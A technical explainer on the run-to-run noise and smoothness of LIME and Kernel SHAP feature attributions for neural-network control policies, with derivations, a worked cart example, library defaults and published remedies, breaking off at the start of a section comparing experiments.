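# Noise and Smoothness of LIME and Kernel SHAP Attributions for Neural Network Control Policies

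## What LIME and Kernel SHAP compute for a control policy

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain single outputs of a machine-learning model. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and SHAP for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Given one input, each method assigns every feature a number, called an attribution, as a measure of how much the feature mattered to the output. Both methods run the model on altered inputs and fit a small linear model to the results. They don't use the model's internals, so they work on any model that can be run, including large neural networks.

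*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and tested it on text and image classifiers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived Kernel SHAP by changing how LIME weights the samples in its fit. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists both methods among the tools that reinforcement learning adopted from work on classifiers. *ReShap* (2026) uses SHAP to attribute a policy's actions to the features of each state the policy visits.

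Attributions for a controller are useful only if they stay stable when nothing relevant has changed. They can change anyway when someone re-runs the method on the same input, when the input shifts slightly, or from one moment to the next as the controller acts. What each method calculates helps explain why LIME and Kernel SHAP behave differently in these situations.

### Attributing one action dimension

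A policy is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. In continuous control, the action is a vector of real numbers, such as torques or thrusts. For example, in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained a robot arm to push and pull a lever. Its policy is a neural network with eight inputs, or state features: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distance to the lever, the lever's current angle and its target angle. The network has four outputs, or action dimensions. Three set the relative movement of the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints, and the fourth opens the gripper if it is zero or positive and closes it if it is negative.

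Each action dimension gets its own set of attributions, because a feature can strongly affect the elbow and barely affect the gripper. For the arm, this gives 8 × 4 = 32 attributions per state. From here on, a_k(x) is the policy's output for action dimension k in state x, and d is the number of state features.

The arm's policy is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same action. Many other policies sample the action at random, often from a normal distribution with a fixed variance and a mean that depends on the state. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) handles this case by explaining the mean, since the probability of any exact action is generally zero. Explaining the sampled action would also add the policy's randomness to that of the explanation method.

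### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME as a search for a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a chosen input. For one action dimension and continuous features, LIME works as follows.

1. Draw n perturbed states by changing all the features at random.
2. Call the policy on each perturbed state and record a_k.
3. Give each perturbed state the weight exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is its distance from the explained state and ν is the kernel width. A small ν makes the weight fall off quickly.
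4. Fit a linear function of the features to the recorded actions by ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients.
5. Read off the coefficient of each feature. That is its attribution.

Most people use the official LIME Python library, whose defaults differ from this description in ways that matter for control. According to its documentation, the library uses 5,000 samples, ridge regression and a kernel width of 0.75·√d. Unless the user sets `sample_around_instance` to true, it draws the perturbed states from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data. For a policy, "training data" means whatever stored states the user supplies. The default samples therefore surround the average of those states, however far the explained state is from it, and only the sample weights bring the fit closer to the explained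 state.

LIME's proximity weights shift the centre of the samples only slightly towards the explained state. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the weighted centre as (ν²μ + σ²ξ)/(ν² + σ²), where ν is the kernel width, μ the training mean, σ the spread of the samples and ξ the explained input. The library measures distance in standard deviations, so σ is 1, and with eight features ν² is 4.5. The centre therefore lies 1/5.5, or about 18 percent, of the way from the training mean to the explained state. For the robot arm, a "local" explanation with these settings mostly describes how the policy behaves around its average state. Setting `sample_around_instance` to true moves the centre to the explained state. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* mentions a related proposal by Laugel and colleagues (2018) to sample close to the input instead of sampling widely and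 weighting afterwards.

By default, the library also cuts every continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the steps that follow. For each perturbed state and each feature, LIME picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution. The policy receives these values, while the regression receives only a 1 for each feature whose bin matches that of the explained state and a 0 for each feature whose bin does not. The distance D² is then the number of features whose bins differ.

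With the default kernel width, a perturbed state that shares no bins with the explained state still has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, compared with 1 for a perfect match, regardless of the number of features. (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default width as √(0.75·d), which would make the weights even flatter, but the library's documentation and code both use 0.75·√d.) *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the binned sample as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one. The setting `sample_around_instance` does not make the binned sample more local, because LIME's code uses it only when binning is off.

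Two other details of the library can spoil an analysis without warning. By default it reports only ten features, so it omits seven of the attributions for a policy with seventeen inputs unless the user raises the limit. In regression mode, it explains only one output at a time. If the user's function returns the whole action vector, the code keeps the first component and drops the rest. Explaining the robot arm therefore requires a separate function for each of the four action dimensions, and 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 model calls (evaluations of the policy on one input) per state.

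### Kernel SHAP, step by step

SHAP is based on Shapley's 1953 method for fairly dividing a sum that several players earn together. How much a player adds can depend on who has already joined, so the method considers every order in which the players could join and averages the change in the total when that player joins. For a control policy, the players are the state features and the sum is the action.

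This requires a value for the action when only some features are "known". Call such a subset S a coalition. The features in S keep the values they have in the explained state x. For all the others, SHAP borrows values from background data, a set of stored states, and averages the policy's output over them:

v(S) = average over background states b of a_k(x on S, b elsewhere)

The Shapley value of feature i is then

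φ_i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials count the orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Filling in the missing features from other states treats features as independent, which is why Lundberg and Lee present it as an approximation. Features of physical systems are rarely independent. In the robot arm, the joint angles and the distances to the lever carry much of the same information, so a hybrid that keeps the distances but takes its joint angles from another moment may describe a posture the arm cannot reach. The policy still produces an action for that hybrid, and the action is included in the average.

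Computing the formula directly requires evaluating 2^d coalitions. Kernel SHAP gets the same values from a regression, which also works when there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all.

1. Choose coalitions S. Write each as a row of ones (feature kept) and zeros (feature replaced).
2. For each coalition, build one hybrid state per background state, call the policy on all of them and average to get v(S).
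3. Give the coalition the weight (d − 1) / (C(d,|S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)), where C(d,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Fit a linear function of the ones and zeros to the values v(S) by weighted least squares.
5. Read off the coefficients. They are the SHAP values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting, with no ridge penalty, makes the regression return the Shapley values when it covers every coalition. The weight depends only on how many features the coalition keeps, not on distance, and it is largest for very small and very large coalitions. With eight features, a coalition that keeps one or seven of them has a weight of 0.125, and a coalition that keeps four has 0.00625, a twentieth as much. Very small coalitions show most clearly what one feature does on its own, and very large ones show most clearly what is lost when it is removed.

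For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight turns into two exact constraints. The intercept must equal v(∅), the policy's average action over the background data, and the whole fit must pass through the actual action. Together they give the sum rule:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_d = a_k(x) − average action

The *Theoretical Framework* paper applies the same identity to continuous control, where the Shapley values sum to the difference between the expected action when all features are known and the expected action when none are. LIME has no equivalent identity, so its coefficients need not sum to any particular value.

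Because of the sum rule, the choice of background data also determines what the attributions explain. Remman and colleagues ran fifteen test episodes on the real arm, removed those containing the events they wanted to explain, and used the remaining states as background. Their attributions therefore explain why the arm acted differently from its average over ordinary operation. If the background were a single resting posture, the attributions would explain why the arm acted differently from how it acts in that posture.

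The SHAP documentation sets the default number of coalitions to 2d + 2,048 for d features, which can cover every coalition without sampling for a policy with up to eleven features. The R package *kernelshap* returns exact values, given the background data, for up to eight features. The robot arm has 254 coalitions besides the empty and the full one. With 100 background states, they require 25,400 model calls, somewhat more than LIME's 20,000, but the Python SHAP library handles all four action dimensions in the same pass. Since version 0.47.0, that library has also kept only the ten strongest features by default. A user who runs both LIME and SHAP on their defaults for a policy with more than ten features therefore compares two shortlists, which may contain different features.

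### A slope and a contribution

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a weighted linear model to a policy's responses, a similarity that Lundberg and Lee emphasize. However, the two methods' outputs mean different things.

With binning off, a LIME coefficient is a slope that estimates how fast the action changes as the feature changes, averaged over the weighted samples. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reports a precise version of this result by Agarwal and colleagues, in which a variant of LIME for continuous data gives, in expectation, the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. The slope's unit is the action's unit divided by the feature's unit, for instance newton-metres per radian. The feature's value in the explained state affects the slope only by determining where the weighted samples lie.

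A feature's SHAP value is its contribution to the difference between the policy's action and the average action, in the units of the action. When Remman and colleagues explained a moment at which the arm was pushing the lever, all but one of the features had negative SHAP values for the gripper. A negative output closes the gripper, so nearly every feature moved the output towards "closed". A list of slopes could not be read that way, because in a linear policy a feature with a steep slope contributes nothing when it is at its average.

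A linear policy with two features makes the difference visible. Let a cart feel a force of

a = 2x₁ − x₂

newtons, where x₁ is its distance from a target in centimetres and x₂ its velocity in centimetres per second. The further away the target, the harder the pull, and the faster the cart moves, the more the controller brakes. The explained state is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, so the force is 5 newtons. In the stored states x₁ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and x₂ averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average force is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0.

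With binning off, the forces recorded at LIME's perturbed states all lie exactly on a plane. The regression recovers that plane under any weighting, so the slopes are 2 and −1, apart from a shrinkage of well under one percent from the ridge penalty. The library fits the regression to standardised features, so it prints slopes per standard deviation, which are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviations restores the original units. According to the roadmap in the LIME repository, regression explanations are hard to interpret when features are on different scales, and this applies to a state that mixes angles, distances and velocities.

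Kernel SHAP needs four values. With no feature known, v(∅) = 0. With only x₁ known, v = 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. With only x₂ known, v = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. With both known, v = 5. Two features can arrive in two orders, so

φ₁ = ½(4 − 0) + ½(5 − 1) = 4

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(5 − 4) = 1

and 4 + 1 = 5, the actual force minus the average force. The regression gives the same answer: the two one-feature coalitions each have weight ½, and the line through 4 and 1 fits them without error.

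The velocity has a slope of −1 and a contribution of +1, and both are correct. The slope is negative because more velocity means less force. The contribution is positive because the cart is moving more slowly than usual, so the controller brakes less than usual, and the velocity accounts for one newton of extra force. Lundberg and Lee give the general rule for linear models with independent features, which is that the SHAP value equals the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. (They also give the model's constant term as the baseline, but this satisfies the sum rule only when the features average out to zero; in general the baseline is the average output.) SelfExplainML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* includes an option to convert slopes into contributions in the same way, by multiplying each LIME coefficient by the feature's centred value. Here that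 gives 2 × 2 = 4 and −1 × −1 = 1, which are exactly the SHAP values. On a curved policy the two may differ, because the slope near one state does not determine how much the action there differs from the action at the average state.

Default LIME, which uses quartile bins, fits neither description neatly. Each coefficient compares the explained state's bin with the other three, so it has the same unit as the action. *Explaining the Explainer* proved that for a linear model, each binned coefficient is the partial derivative times a factor that depends on the bin. This factor is negative in the lowest quartile, which is where the cart's velocity lies. If both features follow a normal distribution, default LIME gives the cart about 5.5 newtons for distance and +0.9 for velocity. These signs agree with SHAP's but not with those of unbinned LIME.

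| Method and setting | Distance x₁ | Velocity x₂ | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, binning off, original units | 2 | −1 | newtons per unit of the feature |
| LIME, binning off, as the library prints it | 3 | −0.5 | newtons per standard deviation |
| LIME, default quartile bins | about 5.5 | about 0.9 | newtons |
| Kernel SHAP | 4 | 1 | newtons |

All four rows describe the same policy in the same state. Subtracting such numbers to see which method "varies more" will mix differences in units with differences in variation.

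### Three kinds of unsteadiness

Run-to-run noise is the spread of an attribution when someone repeats the method on the same state with new random seeds. Garreau and von Luxburg show it in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, where they usually run LIME 100 times on one input and plot the range of each coefficient. Suppose the lever angle's attribution for the robot arm's elbow joint is 0.30 in one run and 0.26 in the next. The state and policy are the same, so the 0.04 difference comes entirely from the random draws. The typical difference between two such runs is the noise floor. A smaller change can't be distinguished from a re-run, even if it has another cause.

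Smoothness across states is how little the attributions change between nearby states once run-to-run noise is removed. To measure it, one averages many runs in each state, or calculates the attributions exactly where possible, and compares the results. If the lever turns by 0.01 radians and the averaged attribution goes from 0.28 to 0.29, the explanation is smooth there. A change from 0.28 to −0.10 would mean it is not smooth, and averaging more runs would not help. Such a jump may come from the policy, whose output can change abruptly, or from the method, for example when a feature crosses the edge of a LIME bin.

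Smoothness over time is how little the attributions change between successive time steps of a trajectory, the sequence of states that the policy passes through as it acts. The motion determines the distance between the states being compared. In one episode in the study by Remman and colleagues, the arm grasps the lever and pulls it just afterwards. If the attributions for the gripper change sharply between those moments, this may be because the arm has begun a different part of its task. Attributions that stayed flat through the grasp would be smoother over time, but they might fail to reflect the event.

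## Where run-to-run noise comes from in each method

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear function to randomly chosen evaluations of the policy, so a new random seed can change the attributions. The change tends to be larger when the linear function fits poorly or the fit uses few evaluations. The fit is poor for LIME where the policy bends or jumps, and for Kernel SHAP where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Kernel SHAP can avoid sampling altogether when a policy has few enough features, as many controllers do.

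### LIME: noise from misfit

LIME's data contain no random measurement errors, which are what make the coefficients uncertain in most regressions. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME* that every output comes from the model itself, so every sample lies exactly on the model's surface. For a deterministic policy, LIME's slopes are therefore noisy only because a linear function can't fully reproduce the policy.

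To see how much noise this causes, take LIME with binning off, one feature, and n samples of equal weight. Let u be a sample's offset from the explained state, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The action at each sample is

a = α + βu + e

where α + βu is the line LIME would find with unlimited samples, and e is what that line misses. With n samples, the error in the fitted slope is roughly

(sum of u·e) / (sum of u²)

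The denominator is close to nσ². The numerator adds up n independent terms that average zero. If the size of e is unrelated to u, each term has variance σ²τ², where τ² is the average of e². The numerator then has variance nσ²τ², and dividing by (nσ²)² gives

variance of the slope ≈ τ²/(nσ²)

The typical error is the square root of this, τ/(σ√n), so halving the error takes four times as many model calls. The same formula holds for each of several independent features, where e is the misfit of the whole linear function. For the linear cart policy of the previous section, τ is zero, so unbinned LIME has practically no run-to-run noise.

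Sampling closer to the explained state reduces σ, which alone would raise the noise. But it also changes τ, because a smaller neighbourhood contains less of the policy's shape, so the net effect on the noise depends on that shape. The table gives the standard deviation of the slope across seeds, for 5,000 samples and a state exactly on the bend, kink or step.

| Policy near the state | Misfit τ | Noise at σ = 1 | Noise at σ = 0.1 |
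|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth bend, a = u²/2 | 0.71σ² | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| Kink, a = max(0, u) | 0.30σ | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.0043 | 0.043 |

(For the bend and the kink, e is largest where u is largest, so the simple formula is too low. The table uses the full expression, the average of u²e² divided by nσ⁴, which gives five times the variance for the bend and three times for the kink.)

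A narrower neighbourhood therefore makes LIME steadier on a smooth policy, makes no difference at a kink, and makes it noisier at a step. At the step, the slope of the feature that causes the jump also grows as the neighbourhood shrinks, so its noise stays the same relative to its slope. The slopes of the other features don't grow to match their noise. The misfit e is in the numerator for every feature, so even a feature that the policy ignores, with a true slope of zero, has a noise of 0.043.

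Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, so their raw outputs contain steep ramps but no true steps. In a neighbourhood narrower than the ramp, the policy looks smooth again. Steps appear when someone instead explains a command derived from the raw output, such as the robot arm's "open or closed" gripper command, which has a step at zero.

LIME's default quartile bins add noise even to a linear policy, because the regression can't account for differences in the policy's output within a bin or among the three bins that don't contain the explained input's value. For the cart, with normally distributed features and default settings, the velocity's attribution of about 0.9 newtons varies by about 0.06 newtons from run to run. Nearly all of this noise comes from the distance feature, whose variation the bins capture poorly.

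### How weighting uses up LIME's samples

Because LIME relies on weights to make an explanation local, its samples keep the full spread of the stored data, and a small kernel width ν makes most of them count for almost nothing. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This equals n when all weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when a single sample dominates.

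Suppose the explained state lies at the sampling centre and every standardised feature follows a standard normal distribution. Each feature then contributes a factor exp(−u²/2ν²) to the weight. The average of this factor is ν/√(1+ν²), and the average of its square is ν/√(2+ν²). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives the share of the samples that remains per feature:

ν√(2+ν²)/(1+ν²)

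The shares for each feature multiply. At ν = 0.5 each share is 0.6, so with eight features the combined share is 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017, and 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 84.

| Kernel width ν | Share kept per feature | Effective samples out of 5,000 | Spread of the weighted samples | Shrinkage from the ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.12 (the default, 0.75√8) | 0.98 | 4,370 | 0.90 | 0.05% |
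| 1 | 0.87 | 1,580 | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 84 | 0.45 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | about 1 | 0.24 | over 99% |

The spread is measured in standard deviations of the stored data. At the default width it is 0.90, so LIME is steady from run to run there largely because it is barely local.

Weighting can reverse the result for smooth policies. When the kernel is narrow and the policy is smooth, τ² shrinks like ν⁴, the squared spread like ν² and the effective sample size like ν^d. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the variance is then proportional to ν^(2−d). A narrower kernel therefore still lowers the noise with one feature, but with eight features, halving an already narrow kernel makes the typical error eight times as large. Narrowing the kernel from the default width to 0.5 roughly doubles the noise that a smooth bend in one feature causes in the slopes of the others, and multiplies the noise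 from a step by about twelve.

These figures are for a state at the sampling centre, where LIME has the most samples nearby. By default the centre is the average of the stored states, and most states a controller visits lie some way from it. If a state is ξ standard deviations from the average in one feature, the share for that feature is multiplied by a further exp(−ξ²/((1+ν²)(2+ν²))). For a state one standard deviation away in all eight features, the default width still leaves about 3,500 effective samples. A width of 0.5 leaves about five, fewer than the nine numbers the regression estimates.

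In such a case, the ridge penalty keeps the regression from failing but dominates the fit. The library fixes the penalty's strength at 1, so the slopes shrink more when the samples' total weight is smaller. At ν = 0.5 and at the sampling centre, 5,000 samples have an expected total weight of 8, and the penalty shrinks every slope by 38 percent. One standard deviation away in each feature, it shrinks them by about 94 percent. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, identified the combination of tiny weights and a fixed penalty as the main cause of LIME's instability on images. Visani and colleagues had already argued that the penalty does more harm than good, since ridge regression is meant for noisy data and LIME's data have no noise.

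The penalty shrinks both the slopes and the differences between runs, so attributions close to zero can show very little noise even when LIME's fit captures almost nothing about the policy.

### Kernel SHAP: noise from sampled coalitions

Randomness in Kernel SHAP can come from the coalitions it evaluates and from the background states that supply the missing values. If the background is fixed, the value v(S) of each coalition is also fixed, so runs can differ only in which coalitions enter the regression.

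Kernel SHAP's regression approximates each v(S) by the average action plus the attributions of the features in S. It leaves a misfit only where features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. If the action is x₁² + x₂², LIME's slopes are noisy because the action is curved in both features, but Kernel SHAP fits it exactly because each feature adds the same amount to every coalition. If the action is x₁·x₂, the features interact and both methods leave a misfit. Action limits also create interactions, because once some features have pushed a torque to its maximum, another feature pushing in the same direction adds nothing.

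When Kernel SHAP draws n coalitions at random in proportion to its weights, an argument like the one for LIME gives, for large n,

variance of an attribution ≈ c·τ²/n, with c = (1 − 1/d) / (½ − p)

Here τ² is the average squared misfit over the sampled coalitions, and p is the probability that a coalition contains two given features. This again assumes that the size of the misfit is unrelated to which features the coalition contains. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) gives a formula for p, which makes c about 4.5 for eight features and 6.4 for seventeen. The formula above has no σ because Kernel SHAP either keeps or replaces each feature and has no neighbourhood to narrow. Because of the sum rule, if one attribution is too high in a given run, others must be too low.

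Covert and Lee proved that the variance of a modified, unbiased version of Kernel SHAP falls as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. They did not prove this for the standard version, but in their experiments its variance times n stayed constant. The standard version estimates both sides of its regression equations from the same random coalitions. This makes it harder to analyse but also less noisy, because the errors on the two sides partly cancel. On four datasets of census, bank, credit and cancer records, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy as the standard version, whose bias was negligible.

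Attributions for many control policies have none of this noise, because the Python library's default budget covers every coalition for up to eleven features. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, eleven features have 2,046, within the budget of 2,070, while twelve have 4,094, well over the budget of 2,072. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *shapr* that the library includes every coalition of a given size when a random sample would be expected to cover them all, and draws the rest at random. With eleven or fewer features, nothing is left to draw, so a re-run with a fixed background returns the same attributions.

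Among the standard test tasks in the Gymnasium library, the pendulum has three state features, the lunar lander has eight, and the hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, has eleven. Default Kernel SHAP has no coalition noise on any of these tasks or on the robot arm, while LIME is random at any number of features. With eleven features, the SHAP library's default limit of ten reported features drops one attribution. According to the SHAP documentation, the `l1_reg` setting controls this limit, and setting it to "num_features(11)" restores the missing attribution.

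### When there are too many coalitions to list

The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot in the same library, has 17 state features and therefore 131,070 coalitions. The default budget is 2,082. By the rule that Jullum and colleagues describe, the Python library can include all 306 coalitions that keep or replace only one or two features, which carry about 48 percent of the total weight. It fills the remaining 1,776 places in the budget at random, and this sampling causes the noise.

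Covert and Lee's main remedy is paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement, the coalition that keeps the features the first one replaced and replaces those it kept. They proved that pairing lowers the variance of every attribution in the unbiased version, even after counting the extra evaluations. For the standard version they relied on experiments, in which pairing cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, averaging nine.

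Pairing each coalition with its complement works so well because it cancels all the noise from interactions between two features. Such an interaction leaves the same misfit in both coalitions, so their combined effect would be to shift every attribution by the same amount. That shift is impossible because the attributions must add up to a fixed total. Only interactions among three or more features still cause noise.

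Later work has improved on these 2021 results. Ordinary Kernel SHAP weights each coalition by how many times it is drawn, so two coalitions of the same size can get different weights by chance. Olsen and Jullum replaced these counts with weights calculated from each coalition's probability of being drawn at least once. According to Jullum and colleagues, combining this correction with pairing matches the accuracy of the standard method with 5 to 50 percent of the coalitions.

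Covert and Lee also proposed that sampling stop when the largest standard error among the attributions falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If the attributions for the arm's elbow ran from −0.2 to 0.3 and t were 0.01, sampling would continue until every standard error was below 0.005. If the largest standard error were 0.02 after 500 coalitions, reducing it to a quarter of that would take sixteen times as many coalitions, or 8,000.

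The R package *kernelshap* combines this rule with pairing and an exact treatment of the smallest and largest coalitions. Its default t is 0.005, and every output must meet the criterion separately, so the action dimension that converges slowest determines the number of model calls. The package also returns the standard errors, which estimate the coalition noise from a single run. Because the rule is relative, in states where the action is close to average and all the attributions are small, the method may use many model calls to separate numbers that hardly matter.

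### Kernel SHAP: the choice of background

A fixed set of background states adds no run-to-run noise, but it does shift the attributions. In the cart example, the stored states have an average distance of 1 centimetre, so using all of them as background gives the distance an attribution of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 newtons. If only 100 of those states are used, and their average distance is 1.2 centimetres, the attribution is 2 × (3 − 1.2) = 3.6 newtons. Every re-run with these 100 states gives the same result, 0.4 newtons below the value for the full data.

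The background becomes a source of noise when each run draws a new one. Shapley values are additive in the following sense: the attribution computed with B background states is the average of the B attributions computed with each state alone. If the states are independent draws, the variance is therefore

variance from the background = (variance of the single-state attributions) / B

The cart's policy is linear and every coalition is evaluated, so all of the noise comes from the choice of background states. With a single background state, the distance attribution changes by 2 newtons for each centimetre of change in that state's distance. The distance has a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres, so the single-state attributions have a standard deviation of 3 newtons. With 100 states, the noise is 3/√100 = 0.3 newtons on an attribution of 4 newtons. For the velocity, it is 0.05 newtons on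 an attribution of 1 newton.

When the user supplies no background, the *kernelshap* package randomly samples 200 of the rows it has to explain, if there are enough. Runs with different seeds can then disagree even for a small model, because its results are exact only for the background used. Saving one background and reusing it removes this disagreement.

Making the attributions more accurate takes more model calls than making them repeatable. Halving the background error takes four times as many background states, and so four times as many model calls. For the robot arm, going from 100 to 400 background states raises the number of calls from 25,400 to 101,600. A fair test of Kernel SHAP therefore gives separate figures for the noise with a fixed background and the noise when the background changes too.

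Unlike fixing the background, fixing the random seed makes LIME or Kernel SHAP repeat the same random draws. The output is then identical each time, but the error from those draws remains.

### Remedies for LIME

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) does this for the step in which LIME selects the few features it will report. This step adds features one at a time, choosing the one that correlates most strongly with what the fit has not yet explained. If two features are nearly tied, a new seed can change which one is chosen. S-LIME tests whether the gap between the top two is large enough that a second, independent run would choose the same feature. If it isn't, the method estimates the necessary sample size, draws more samples and starts again.

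Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME twenty times each on a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of features two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top five features, LIME with 1,000 samples scored 0.26 and 0.18 on two patients, while S-LIME scored 1.0 and 0.78. S-LIME was allowed up to 100,000 samples, a hundred times as many as LIME used. It needs a limit because the sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap in importance between features, so two equally important features would keep it running forever.

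For a small controller, S-LIME solves only part of the problem. If LIME reports all eight features of the robot arm, their order can vary between runs but the selection can't. S-LIME stabilizes the order, but its test does not directly control the error in the attributions.

GLIME, a framework by Tan and colleagues, uses samples more efficiently than LIME by building the weights into the sampling. It draws nearby samples more often, then weights all samples equally. One version converges to the same explanation as LIME. Another samples from a normal distribution around the input, so its neighbourhood differs from LIME's.

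The GLIME experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each. At the default kernel width for images, LIME's top-20 features had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 across seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. Removing only the ridge penalty from LIME helped only a little, because almost all the sample weights were near zero and the regression had too little information for a stable solution.

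The GLIME paper also concludes that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but its proof only gives a number of samples that is enough for each method. That number is far larger for LIME, but the proof doesn't rule out that fewer would do. The image results also don't carry over to LIME's default for tabular data, where the kernel is so wide that the weights stay large. GLIME's approach matters for controllers once someone narrows the kernel. In the eight-feature example with ν = 0.5, drawing all 5,000 samples from the narrower neighbourhood would leave about a sixth of the noise from a step, with no additional model calls. The LIME library has no setting for this. Its `sample_around_instance` option moves the centre of the samples but keeps their full spread.

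OptiLIME keeps LIME's sampling and looks for the widest kernel that still reaches a minimum R² set by the user. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the linear fit reproduces. Visani and colleagues reasoned that a wider kernel gives steadier slopes but a worse fit, and they found this pattern on a curve with a single feature. However, they treated the misfit as constant when they argued for stability. On a smooth one-feature policy, the misfit falls so quickly that a narrower kernel should reduce the absolute noise, so part of their result may come from their stability index, which tests whether coefficients are statistically equal. With more than two features, weighting does make narrow kernels noisier, so the advice to use a wider kernel holds.

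The search requires many model calls. The example in the paper uses 20 trial widths and 40 refinements. With 5,000 samples per trial, that is 300,000 calls for one action dimension in one state, or 1.2 million for all four dimensions of the robot arm. If the chosen width changes from one state to the next, the neighbourhood changes with it, and attributions from different states are harder to compare. The paper's widths also need converting, because its kernel divides the squared distance by the width itself. A width of 0.3 there corresponds to ν = 0.39.

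### Further remedies for Kernel SHAP

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, reduce the noise by approximating the original model around the explained input with a quadratic model whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly. They estimate the Shapley values of both models from the same random coalitions, then subtract a suitable multiple of the quadratic model's known error from the estimate for the original. If the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its former size, so a correlation of 0.9 would remove 81 percent of it.

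In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments with neural networks, using Kernel SHAP and treating features as independent, the change in variance ranged from an 86 percent reduction on cancer data to a 1 percent increase on census data. They attribute the weaker results to steep gradients, which make the quadratic approximation poor. The method also requires first and second derivatives. Networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear and have no useful second derivatives, so the user must approximate them with additional model calls.

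Goldwasser and Hooker's correction overlaps with paired sampling in this setting, although they present it as an addition. A quadratic model contains interactions between at most two features, and pairing already cancels the noise from those interactions. With pairing and a fixed background, the quadratic model's error is zero, so the correction has nothing to subtract. It can still help when the background changes between draws. They also tried Covert and Lee's suggestion of estimating the variance of standard Kernel SHAP from several small groups of samples, but this occasionally gave badly wrong values, so they used a least-squares formula instead.

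*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single large regression with a series of small ones. Each step draws a new batch of coalitions and blends its result with the previous estimate, and a penalty limits how far one unlucky batch can move the attributions. On four datasets, the basic version averaged 0.5 to 8.5 seconds, compared with 3.1 to 12.6 seconds for Kernel SHAP. Its attributions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with Kernel SHAP's, with the lowest correlation on the only neural network tested.

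The gain in speed is better supported than the gain in stability. The paper's theorem bounds the variance at (1 − t)² times that of Kernel SHAP on one batch, where t is the share of the old estimate in the blend, but the proof in the appendix ends with the weaker claim that the variance is "at most of the same order". The stronger bound can't hold in general, because as the penalty approaches zero, the update formula returns the Kernel SHAP result for the latest batch alone, with all of its variance. The stopping rule may also stop too early, because it treats successive estimates as independent although each one builds on the last. The tests attribute the model's prediction error to its features. A policy usually has no correct action to compare with, so applying the method to a controller requires attributing a different quantity.

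For a small policy network, evaluating every coalition may be simpler than any of these methods. With 17 features and 100 background states, this takes about 13 million model calls per state. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, that is roughly two trillion arithmetic operations, which a current graphics card can do in about a second. The *kernelshap* documentation advises against exact calculation for more than ten features, which is sensible for general-purpose software and slow models. Each additional feature doubles the number of model calls, so the calculation would take around a thousand times as long with 27 features, and sampling would again be more practical.

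## Experiments that re-run both methods on the same input

The recent experiments comparing the run-to-run noise of LIME and Kernel SHAP use classifiers of tabular data, not controllers. In most of them, Kernel SHAP's attributions vary less between runs. The size of its advantage depends on the number of features, whether the background data stays fixed, and how many times each method calls the model.

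### A noise floor for each method

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest of 200 decision trees to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model uses 12 features, four numeric and eight categorical. Patel then kept the model fixed and explained its predicted probability for the same 120 people throughout the study.

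| Setting | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per explanation | 5,000 perturbed inputs | 1,500 coalitions |
| Background rows per coalition | none | 40 |
| Model calls per explanation | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Runs per person | 5 | 3 |
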